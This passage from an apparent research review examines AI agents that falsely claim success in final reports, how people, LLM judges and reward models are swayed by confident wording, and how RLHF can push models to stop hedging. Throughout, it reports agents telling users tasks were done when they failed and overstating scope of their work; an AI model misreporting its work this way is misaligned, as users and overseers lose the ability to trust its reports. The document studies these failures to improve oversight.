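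| Agent's statement | Succeeded | Failed | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success | 173 | 74 | 70% |
| Admitted failure | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| No statement | 9 | 345 | – |

Comparing 97% with 70% exaggerates how much more informative admissions of failure were than claims of success, because 73% of all attempts failed. Admissions made at random would have been right 73% of the time, and random claims of success 27%. Likelihood ratios correct for this difference in base rates. An admission multiplied the odds of failure by about 13, and a claim multiplied the odds of success by about 6. Admissions were still the stronger signal, but the figure of 13 is imprecise because it depends on only two wrong admissions.

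When most runs succeed, claims of success can be more reliable than admissions of failure. With the same two ratios and the 82% success rate of Advani's customer-service runs, a claim of success would be right 97% of the time and an admission of failure only 74% of the time. AppWorld's admissions were all correct, but they also came from agents that usually failed. An admission is good evidence of failure in all these studies, but that doesn't mean readers can always trust admissions more than claims.

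Agents that made no statement failed as often as those that admitted failure (97%). Nearly all had run out of tool calls or simulated time before they could report. A missing final report can therefore be as strong a warning as "I could not complete this task", and researchers who drop such runs from their data lose that warning.

GPT-6 Astra, the best-performing system, also reported its failures most accurately. In its 20 failed attempts, it reported failure 14 times and falsely claimed success 3 times. With one agent program, Claude Opus 5 reported failure in 14 of 38 failed attempts and falsely claimed success in 13. With another, it reported failure in 12 of 41 and falsely claimed success in 11. Of Gemini 3.6 Flash's 37 statements, 19 were false claims of success.

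Admissions of failure are of limited use mainly because agents rarely make them. In CodeActionBench, agents admitted failure in 15% of failed attempts. The comparable figures were 20% for incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, 24% for AppWorld failures with a recorded status and 44% for Advani's customer-service failures. A reader who investigates only runs with an admission will waste little effort where failure is common, but will miss most of the failures.

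## How people respond to confident and hedged wording

A false claim of success does most of its harm when a reader believes it and doesn't check. Whether readers believe such claims is a question of cue use in the lens model. Research on cue use began with human advisors and witnesses.

### The confidence heuristic

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who had estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. Two-thirds said they would rather hire that advisor, according to Wake Forest University (2001).

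Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. The shortcut works if confidence usually goes with accuracy, as it does for eyewitnesses at a well-run first lineup, but not if a speaker sounds equally sure whether right or wrong.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain.

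### When a confident speaker is wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested what happens when people discover a speaker's mistake. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In one, 48 students read a courtroom transcript about a campus theft, in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness was wrong about when the thief had left the room. Students found the confident witness more credible if their version had no error, but the uncertain witness more credible if it did.

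In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first, they believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible. Both witnesses had made a mistake, but the confident one lost more credibility for having been so sure.

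MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a valid cue until they learn how well a particular speaker's confidence matches the facts. They also argue that credibility depends on whether the speaker had good reason for the belief. If the same holds for agents, an agent that wrongly says "this is fixed" should lose less trust if it had run sensible tests than if it had run none.

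### Why the correction needs feedback

In both of Tenney and colleagues' experiments, the researchers told participants about the error. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when people have to pay for that information or can't get it at all. Their 377 participants guessed the weights of five people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, they heard an advisor's estimate and could revise their own. Some advisors were about 95% confident and others about 30%, and in each group some were always right and some always wrong. The researchers measured how far participants moved toward the advice:

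persuasiveness = change in the participant's estimate ÷ initial distance from the advice

A participant who guesses 150 pounds, hears advice of 170 and changes the guess to 166 has moved 16 of the 20 pounds, for a score of 0.8. A score of 1 means the participant adopted the advice completely.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Persuasiveness of confident advisors | Persuasiveness of unconfident advisors |
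|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Without feedback, confident advisors were more persuasive and accuracy made no difference. With free feedback, accurate advisors were much more persuasive than inaccurate ones (0.82 against 0.53), and the gap between confident and unconfident advisors could be due to chance. Participants also rated advisors who were confident and wrong as the least credible, as in Tenney and colleagues' experiments.

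When participants had to pay for feedback, they bought it an average of 0.63 times out of a possible five for confident advisors, compared with 1.58 times for unconfident ones. Confidence persuaded people and made them less likely to discover that they had been wrong to trust it. Feedback cost one lottery ticket, and a perfect estimate earned only two, so people might check more often if feedback cost less.

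Readers of agent reports differ in how soon they find out that a report was wrong. A developer whose program crashes finds out within seconds, without having to check. A customer whose refund never arrives may find out weeks later. A manager who receives a security audit may never learn that the agent skipped half the files, because nothing visibly goes wrong until someone exploits a flaw. Confident reports that turn out to be wrong backfire in Tenney and colleagues' experiments, but such a report would keep its advantage with a manager who never learned of the error.

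### Learning what a model's markers mean

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people trivia questions about little-known capital cities, each with only the first few words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it about 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and nearly as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They never saw the answers, so they had almost nothing but the wording to go on. Certainty markers may matter less in a full report, which gives readers other information.

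Three new groups of 25 participants then played 50 rounds in which they saw the whole answer and afterwards found out whether their decision was right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. For one group, boosted answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong. After about 20 rounds, this group relied on 99% of the boosted answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

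For another group, five of the confidently worded answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. Participants made the right decision in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, even though the markers were reliable again. A third group saw five right answers with hedges in the first 20 rounds. These participants made the right decision less often at first (66%) but recovered to 98% in the later rounds.

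The group with confident errors scored low in the early rounds mostly because the markers were unreliable, not because participants judged badly. Following the markers would have led to the right decision in about 75% of those rounds, almost exactly what participants achieved. Zhou and colleagues say the group relied too much on boosted answers in these rounds, but about 10 of the roughly 15 boosted answers were right. Relying on all of them would have earned five points, while looking them all up would have earned none.

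The lasting damage is harder to dismiss. Participants in this group relied on 9% of hedged answers, up from 3% in the first experiment, so confident errors seem to have made the meaning of hedges less clear too. Most of their later mistakes probably came from no longer trusting boosted answers. The scoring may have contributed to the difference between the groups, because participants lost a point for trusting a confident wrong answer but only missed gaining one for looking up a hedged right answer. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the scores are probably higher than those of typical users.

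These participants received feedback after every decision, but few readers of agent reports do. Feedback also seems to influence people more than stated confidence does in other settings. A 2022 experiment by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin found that a model's observed accuracy had a larger effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its predictions.

### Reliance in four languages

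Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the first of these experiments with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each participant saw 30 questions in each of their two languages. The researchers then multiplied how often people relied on boosted answers by how often a model's boosted answers were wrong:

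overreliance risk = share of boosted answers relied on × share of boosted answers that are wrong

| Language | Boosted answers relied on | GPT-4o's boosted answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The English figure of 66% is well below the 90% that Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies used different phrases and different kinds of participants, so neither figure should be taken as a general rate at which people trust boosters.

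The comparison between languages is more informative because the same people answered in both. Participants relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones, whether the wording was strong, moderate or weak. Japanese speakers generally hedge more, so a hedge may convey less doubt to them. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, in 59% of its answers. This might have protected readers, but their greater reliance on hedged answers offset some of that protection. The risk figures in the table cover only boosted answers, so they don't show how often Japanese users would be misled overall.

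Terranova and colleagues' Japanese raters gave strongly worded answers low ratings for how sure the AI sounded, whereas Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would rely on the AI. Both results can hold, because a reader can think an answer sounds only fairly sure and still rely on it.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Hedges help a reader only if they make the reader doubt wrong answers more than right ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A person who could see the target pattern but not the pieces told an AI, GPT-4.1, which pieces to place, so an instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece at the top left" could fit two pieces. The AI often just repeated the vague instruction back and said it was done.

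The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
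| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Well-placed hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board did. People accepted the wrong moves that carried these hedges 34% of the time, compared with 59% when they had the description alone.

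The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which an agent couldn't do. In a more realistic test, they asked the AI how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added the same hedge whenever its estimates were spread widely across the pieces. These hedges were barely informative, since about 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the study.

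| Move | Accepted with description only | Accepted when the AI's uncertainty placed the hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right, with hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, no hedge | 56% | 62% |
| Right, no hedge | 69% | 72% |

People rejected many right moves because of a misplaced hedge. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge, but that increase could easily be chance. They did worse overall with the AI's hedges than with the description alone, though that difference could also be chance (p = 0.14). The AI's hedges were clearly less useful than the well-placed ones.

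In lens-model terms, the experiment changed a marker's validity but not its wording, and people used it in much the same way. A hedged wrong move sounded about equally unsure to them whether the researchers had placed the hedge or it followed the AI's own uncertainty. They received no feedback, so they could not learn which kind of hedge they were reading. Newer models might not place hedges much better, since the same measure of uncertainty separated wrong moves from right ones with AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.66 across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

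The precise description is more practical, because an agent can say what it did without knowing whether it was right. It cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, left acceptance of right moves unchanged and didn't make the AI sound less confident. When the AI said "I placed the blue spiral piece", people could notice that they had asked for a pink one. An agent's report could likewise name the exact record it changed or the tests it ran. The study is a limited guide to live work, though, because participants judged recordings and their decisions had no effect on the game.

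Other ways of showing uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that showed people uncertainty at several levels of detail. Marking uncertainty for individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking it for the relations in an answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

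### Errors that human raters miss

Developers often use human ratings to evaluate and train models, so a rater who overlooks a confidently worded error can affect far more than one decision. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked the errors. Because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

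The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer places where a text misrepresented the information in the request. They missed more of both kinds of error when the text was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They also marked more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious text. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

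The researchers acknowledge that their labels, which only estimate the true error rates, are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the comparison leaves out refusals.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly with ratings of overall quality (0.68). Better texts may simply sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that a confident tone raised the ratings. Zhou and colleagues found a weaker pattern in four collections of preference data, where people chose between two texts. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked emphasis. But the texts in each pair also differed in content, so some hedged texts may have been rejected because their content was worse.

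### Everyday conversations

Outside experiments, users rarely say whether a hedge changed their minds. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) searched 489,283 chatbot answers and the messages users sent next for signs of their reactions. In about three-quarters of these exchanges, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified each of those replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday").

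Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. Most features of an answer that went with more checking also went with more challenging. Uncertainty wording was the only one of 11 features that favored checking over challenging across the whole data set, and the difference was small. This fits the idea that people respond to a hedge with a question more than an argument. But the data don't show whether the answers were right, so we can't tell whether users checked the ones that needed it. A user who searched the web without saying so and then carried on would count as accepting the answer.

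Some evidentials also seem hard to use because a phrase like "research shows" often gave the user nothing specific to look up. Appeals to research, experts or other outside authorities appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Some sources may have been lost when the conversations were exported.

### Developers and coding agents

Little direct evidence exists on how developers respond to the wording of coding agents' reports. Yang and colleagues measured how often such reports were unfaithful, but left open how accurate developers perceive them to be. They cite interviews in which developers described overseeing agents after the fact, using the agents' outputs, explanations and summaries of changes. In another study they cite, a programmer relied on a comment in AI-generated code that described behavior the code didn't have. This example involves only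 one person, but it shows that developers can trust an AI's description of code over the code itself.

Developers express more skepticism in surveys. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half didn't trust the output. It also cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing agents' work. These developers may depend most on the agent's final report because they are least able to judge the code. But general distrust doesn't show whether a developer checks a particular report that ends with "all tests pass".

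The evidence that skepticism helps is also indirect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a study that linked programmers' trust in AI suggestions to security flaws in the resulting code. That study predates current coding agents. The researchers also observed programmers' skepticism rather than manipulating it, so the more skeptical programmers may simply have known more about security.

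Researchers could test directly how developers respond to an agent's wording by giving them working and broken patches, each with a confident report, a hedged one or one that names the tests the agent ran, and recording who opens the changed files, who runs the tests and who accepts the patch. They could repeat the test with and without telling developers afterwards whether each patch worked, to see whether developers learn to discount an agent's confident wording, as Tenney and colleagues' participants did with confident witnesses.

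## How AI judges and reward models respond to confident wording

Developers can't read every transcript, so they often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. They also train reward models, which give each answer a score that other models learn from. If these systems respond to wording more than to outcomes, the same bias can affect thousands of grades and shape how future models write.

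### What an LLM judge receives and returns

*AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents, includes a typical judge prompt. The judge receives the user's instruction and the agent's transcript. It must be impartial, look for errors, explain its reasoning and end with a verdict of true or false. A judge that has only this text can't open the database or run the tests, so it has to infer the outcome from the transcript.

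The judges in Advani's experiments returned a yes/no verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, which Advani combined into a failure score:

failure score = 1 − confidence, if the verdict is "completed"

failure score = confidence, if the verdict is "not completed"

A judge that assigns a 90% probability to the agent having finished the task gives a failure score of 0.1, and one that assigns a 70% probability to the agent not having finished gives 0.7.

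Some judges receive only a small part of the transcript, such as the request and the final reply. Others compare an answer with a correct reference answer, or pick the better of two answers.

### The same answers with different markers

EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), was an early test of how wording affects judges. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions and had people mark each one right or wrong. They made three versions of each answer: one with no marker, one with a booster such as "I am confident that", and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges saw a correct reference answer, so they didn't need to rely on the marker.

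The table shows how often each judge accepted the 1,000 answers that GPT-4 had written:

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, with booster | Right, with hedge | Wrong, plain | Wrong, with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
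| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedges made four of the five judges reject more answers, both right and wrong. Because most of the answers were right, this usually made the judges less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% to 76% overall, but only from 88% to 83% on answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Boosters didn't help either, since they didn't lead any judge to accept more right answers.

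Human graders barely reacted to the markers. Nine people, three for each version, graded 100 of the answers with the reference answer in view. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and boosted answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of one judgment out of 300. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors in assertive text, but they had to find the errors themselves. So people may ignore tone mainly when they have something to check the answer against. Most of the LLM judges had the same reference answers and still reacted to the wording.

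The judges also had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when neither answer had a marker. Its accuracy fell to 88.3% when only the right answer was hedged and rose to 96.2% when only the wrong one was. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is below chance, when only the right answer was hedged.

In another test, both answers in a pair could be right. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers. A person might also prefer the plainer of two right answers, so this is more a preference than a mistake. But a developer using this judge to compare models would rank the stronger one lower for expressing doubt.

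### Newer judges

More recent judges seem less sensitive to confident wording. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had ranked and had a model rewrite them, making the better answer less assertive and the worse one more so. They then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong. The shares for 351 rewritten pairs were:

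| Judge | Correct choices that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B, a model trained for grading | 68.4% |

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with tone, since judges can also change their choices on close calls. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude changed 384 choices from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. The test may instead understate the bias in strong judges similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the researchers kept a rewritten pair only if that model still preferred the better answer. This filter was meant to remove pairs whose quality had changed, but it also removed pairs whose tone had misled Gemini. None of the judges is as recent as the strongest models of late 2026.

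Tone can affect a judge's scores more when there is no right answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job interview answers. Confident versions averaged 3.28 and hedged versions 2.61, and every model scored the confident versions higher. This result is harder to call an error than the EMBER results, because an employer might legitimately value confidence in an interview.

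### Telling false success from true success

Advani tested judges on agents' customer-service runs, using 295 runs split about equally between false successes, true successes and honest failures. There were five ways of presenting a run:

- the full transcript
- the transcript without the agent's closing message
- the full transcript with a checklist, which included whether the tool results showed success
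- the user's requests, tool calls and tool results, with all the agent's prose removed
- the full transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn

Three of the judges also received the benchmark's own task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken. The agent itself never had that list. The table shows how well each judge separated false successes from true ones, as AUROCs:

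| Judge | Full transcript | No closing message | Checklist | No agent prose | Turn by turn | Task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | – |

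No setting exceeded 0.65. With about 100 runs of each kind, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so most of the differences between prompts could be due to chance. Claude probably did somewhat better than guessing, while GPT-4o's results were consistent with guessing.

The weak results with the task specification are the most surprising, because the judge could compare the expected actions with the actual ones. One possible reason is that the judges lacked some important details. Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters in the transcripts for the text classifiers, and the judges may have read the same shortened transcripts.

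Advani's method of selecting false successes may have raised the text classifiers' scores, and it may also have lowered the judges' scores. It excluded closing messages with refusals from the false successes but not from the true successes. A judge that treats every refusal as a failure would therefore mark some true successes as failures. If 20% of the true successes looked like failures in this way, a judge that relied on wording alone would have an AUROC of 0.40.

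Advani's practical comparison also exaggerates the gap between judges and classifiers. When each method flagged a tenth of its runs, the best classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 21% of them by flagging a tenth of its runs. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and the classifier still does better, at 0.83 against 0.64.

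### Why honest failures looked worse

Advani also compared the failure scores of false successes with those of honest failures. The AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 across the 25 combinations of judge and prompt, so the judge would give the honest run the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of random pairs, although both runs had failed.

Advani concludes that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. For three of the judges, average failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with confident completion language than for runs with language admitting failure. Some of this gap is reasonable, because a statement such as "I'm unable to process this refund" is good evidence that the agent failed. The mistake is giving a low failure score to a run that falsely claims success.

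Removing the closing message raised the average AUROC for separating false from true success only from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing all the agent's prose raised it only to 0.54. This suggests that the closing message was not the main problem. Honest failures also still looked worse to the judges under both conditions, so the judges must have been responding partly to something other than the prose. The remaining tool calls and user messages may have shown that the agent gave up or handed over the task.

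The AppWorld runs provide another test because they have no closing messages. The judges saw either a list of the agent's software commands alone or that list with the task and a reminder that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change. With the extra information, GPT-4o's AUROC for separating false successes from honest failures rose from 0.39 to 0.54, while Claude's fell from 0.37 to 0.27. These figures can't be compared with the 0.65 ceiling in customer service because the AppWorld test included no true successes.

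Advani suggests that judges treated long, complex sequences of commands as a sign of success. Agents did make more calls in false successes than in honest failures on the hardest tasks (51 against 34), but they made fewer on the easiest tasks (23 against 37), which doesn't fit that explanation. The judges may instead have been responding to repeated attempts at the same action, which were common in honest failures and are a reasonable sign of trouble. The judges also weren't shown the results of the commands, so they had little chance to check whether anything had worked.

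Advani's rewriting experiment is still the best evidence that the wording of the closing message affects judges, since changing only that message changed some verdicts. Confident wording can therefore mislead a judge, but it explains only part of why judges miss false successes. They also seem to have trouble working out from the rest of the transcript whether the task succeeded.

### When a judge checks each step

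A judge can do much better on a simple task with a clear procedure. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a support desk where the agent had to follow fixed steps, such as confirming a customer's eligibility before issuing a refund. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs, producing 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 correct ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the original correct run.

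A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those 200 faults, depending on the type. This could look like partial success, but the judge couldn't have detected any of them. It flagged the correct originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

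The judge that read only the reply flagged none of the 200 faults. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

The judge was much worse at checking the agent's reply than its actions. In 50 other runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply. The judge flagged only 9 of these replies (18%), even though it could see every step the agent took. Eight of the nine contained the same invented sentence.

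These runs were short, and the judge had the procedure in writing. Advani's runs were real agents' conversations with less obvious faults, which may be why reviewing them turn by turn didn't help. The choice of judge also matters, since an 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions as Mohammadi's successful judge flagged all 100 correct runs.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, describe an airline agent that tried to book a flight, received the error "payment amount does not add up", and then told the customer that it had successfully booked the flight. A small judge model with general grading instructions passed the run with high confidence, even though the error was visible in the transcript.

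The researchers had a model revise those instructions using runs with known outcomes. Under the revised instructions, the judge looked for signs such as tool errors. It then marked this run as failed, and it wrongly passed 6 of 52 failed runs, down from 9. That difference could be due to chance, and the judge recognized only 2 of 10 successful runs with either set of instructions.

### Reward models

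A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The standard method interprets the gap between two scores as a prediction:

chance that A is preferred to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 3 means about 95%.

Zhou and colleagues gave a public reward model questions similar to the ones about capital cities in their reliance experiments. They paired each question with only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings with boosters 0.82 and openings with hedges −1.86. Under the formula that converts score gaps into preference probabilities, the gap between the plain and hedged averages implies a 99.7% chance that people would prefer the plain opening.

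The preference data behind this reward model show a much smaller bias. In direct comparisons, hedged texts were chosen 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones, while plain texts were chosen 9% more often than boosted ones. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight preference, but its larger bias could also come from being tested on unfinished answers. These are unusual input, and when no answer follows a hedge, little else in the text can affect the score. One of the four data collections was synthetic, so people may not have made all of the choices.

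In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to one copy of a complete answer and "Confidence: 2" to another, then had reward models score both. The models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better of two different answers was marked with low confidence and the worse with high confidence, the models preferred the worse one much more often than they did without the confidence lines.

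The bias remained in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including some of the best available, on math, reasoning and general knowledge. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". In their view, a good reward model should rank the possible answers in this order:

1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
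3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at choosing right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

Two of these models, from the Skywork V2 family, looked much more robust in the tests by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, where only 6% to 7% of the models' correct choices became wrong. Fein and colleagues used one-sentence answers, so the hedge made up much of the text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues used longer answers to everyday requests, which differed in quality in many ways, so there was more to judge besides the wording.

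Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones, then removed it before the model calculated its score. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. After the change, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, but scored hedged answers higher on the other questions. The models therefore still had some information about whether an answer was right, though it had little effect on their original scores.

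### How scores could teach a model to sound certain

A reward model affects other models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In simplified form, the process could discourage hedging as follows:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose hedged ones slightly less often.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices and gives hedged answers lower scores.
3. A language model writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores them.
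4. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The language model hedges less, even when it has good reason for doubt.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and takes off 0.3 for any hedge. Another reward model follows Fein and colleagues' ideal order, with 1 for right and direct, 0.7 for right and hedged, −0.7 for wrong and hedged, and −1 for wrong and direct. A language model's average reward then depends on how likely it is to be right:

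| Chance of being right | Direct answer, either reward model | Hedged answer, fixed penalty | Hedged answer, ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| 30% | −0.40 | −0.70 | −0.28 |

The fixed penalty always lowers the reward for hedging by 0.3 points, so a model that maximizes its reward will never hedge. Under the ideal order, hedging raises the expected reward whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right.

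Models sound more confident after RLHF. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than boosters, while the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of models before and after training on preferences, and found that their confidence ratings varied widely before training and were mostly high afterward. But these before-and-after comparisons can't show which part of the training made the difference.

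Leng and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. They adjusted a reward model to favor high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then used it to train a language model. That model was better calibrated than one trained with the same confidence prompts and the original reward model. Their second method kept the original reward model but changed how training used its scores, and it also improved calibration over standard RLHF. The scores used in training can therefore affect how confident a model says it is.

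That experiment used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and numerical ratings that the researchers asked for, so it is still an inference that the same process explains unprompted wording in current agents' final reports. Fein and colleagues did not examine whether the biases they found in reward models carry over to the language models trained with those reward models. Agents may also learn confident wording from the human text and example answers used earlier in training, or from a company's instructions to be reassuring.

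Reward models and people both penalized hedges, but neither favored boosters such as "definitely" over plain statements. Training on these preferences should therefore encourage "The refund has been processed" more than "The refund has definitely been processed".

Agents also learn from other kinds of scores. If the score came only from hidden tests, a candid report and a misleading one would earn the same reward, so training would not directly favor either. But a judge that read the final report could reward an agent for writing "successfully updated" even when the update had failed.

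## Checking reports against records and training more informative wording

If confident wording sways readers more than it should, they can compare an agent's claims with the record of its work, so that their judgment depends less on the wording. Developers can also prompt or train models to use wording that better matches how likely the models are to be right.

### Checking one claim at a time

A final report often mixes true claims with doubtful ones, so it helps to check each claim separately:

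1. Split the report into statements that could each be true or false on their own.
2. Find the tool result, file or message that would support each statement.
3. Compare the statement with that record for scope (how much work it covers), conditions (the circumstances in which it holds) and state (the version it applies to).

In the SWE-chat plugin case, the agent's assurance that the plugin would not hang was based on a test with a mock client, a simplified stand-in for OpenCode, the program that loads the plugin. The agent did run the test, but not with OpenCode's real services, so the result did not support a claim about how the plugin would behave in OpenCode itself.

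Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test result, mentioned the mock client and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The user would learn from that sentence what to check next, but not from "should start normally."

Other SWE-chat reports fail in different ways:

- **Scope:** An agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places. In one of them, it had only imported the code for the tooltip and never displayed it.
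- **Conditions:** An agent raised a default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still asked for 100 results each time, so the new default never applied.
- **State:** An agent said its fix was "already on that PR", meaning a pull request. The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent made the fix.

All of these agents had done real work, so a reader who only confirmed that the edits existed would have accepted the claims.

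### Checking evidentials automatically

Since an evidential such as "the tests passed" points to a record and a booster doesn't, software can check evidentials automatically.

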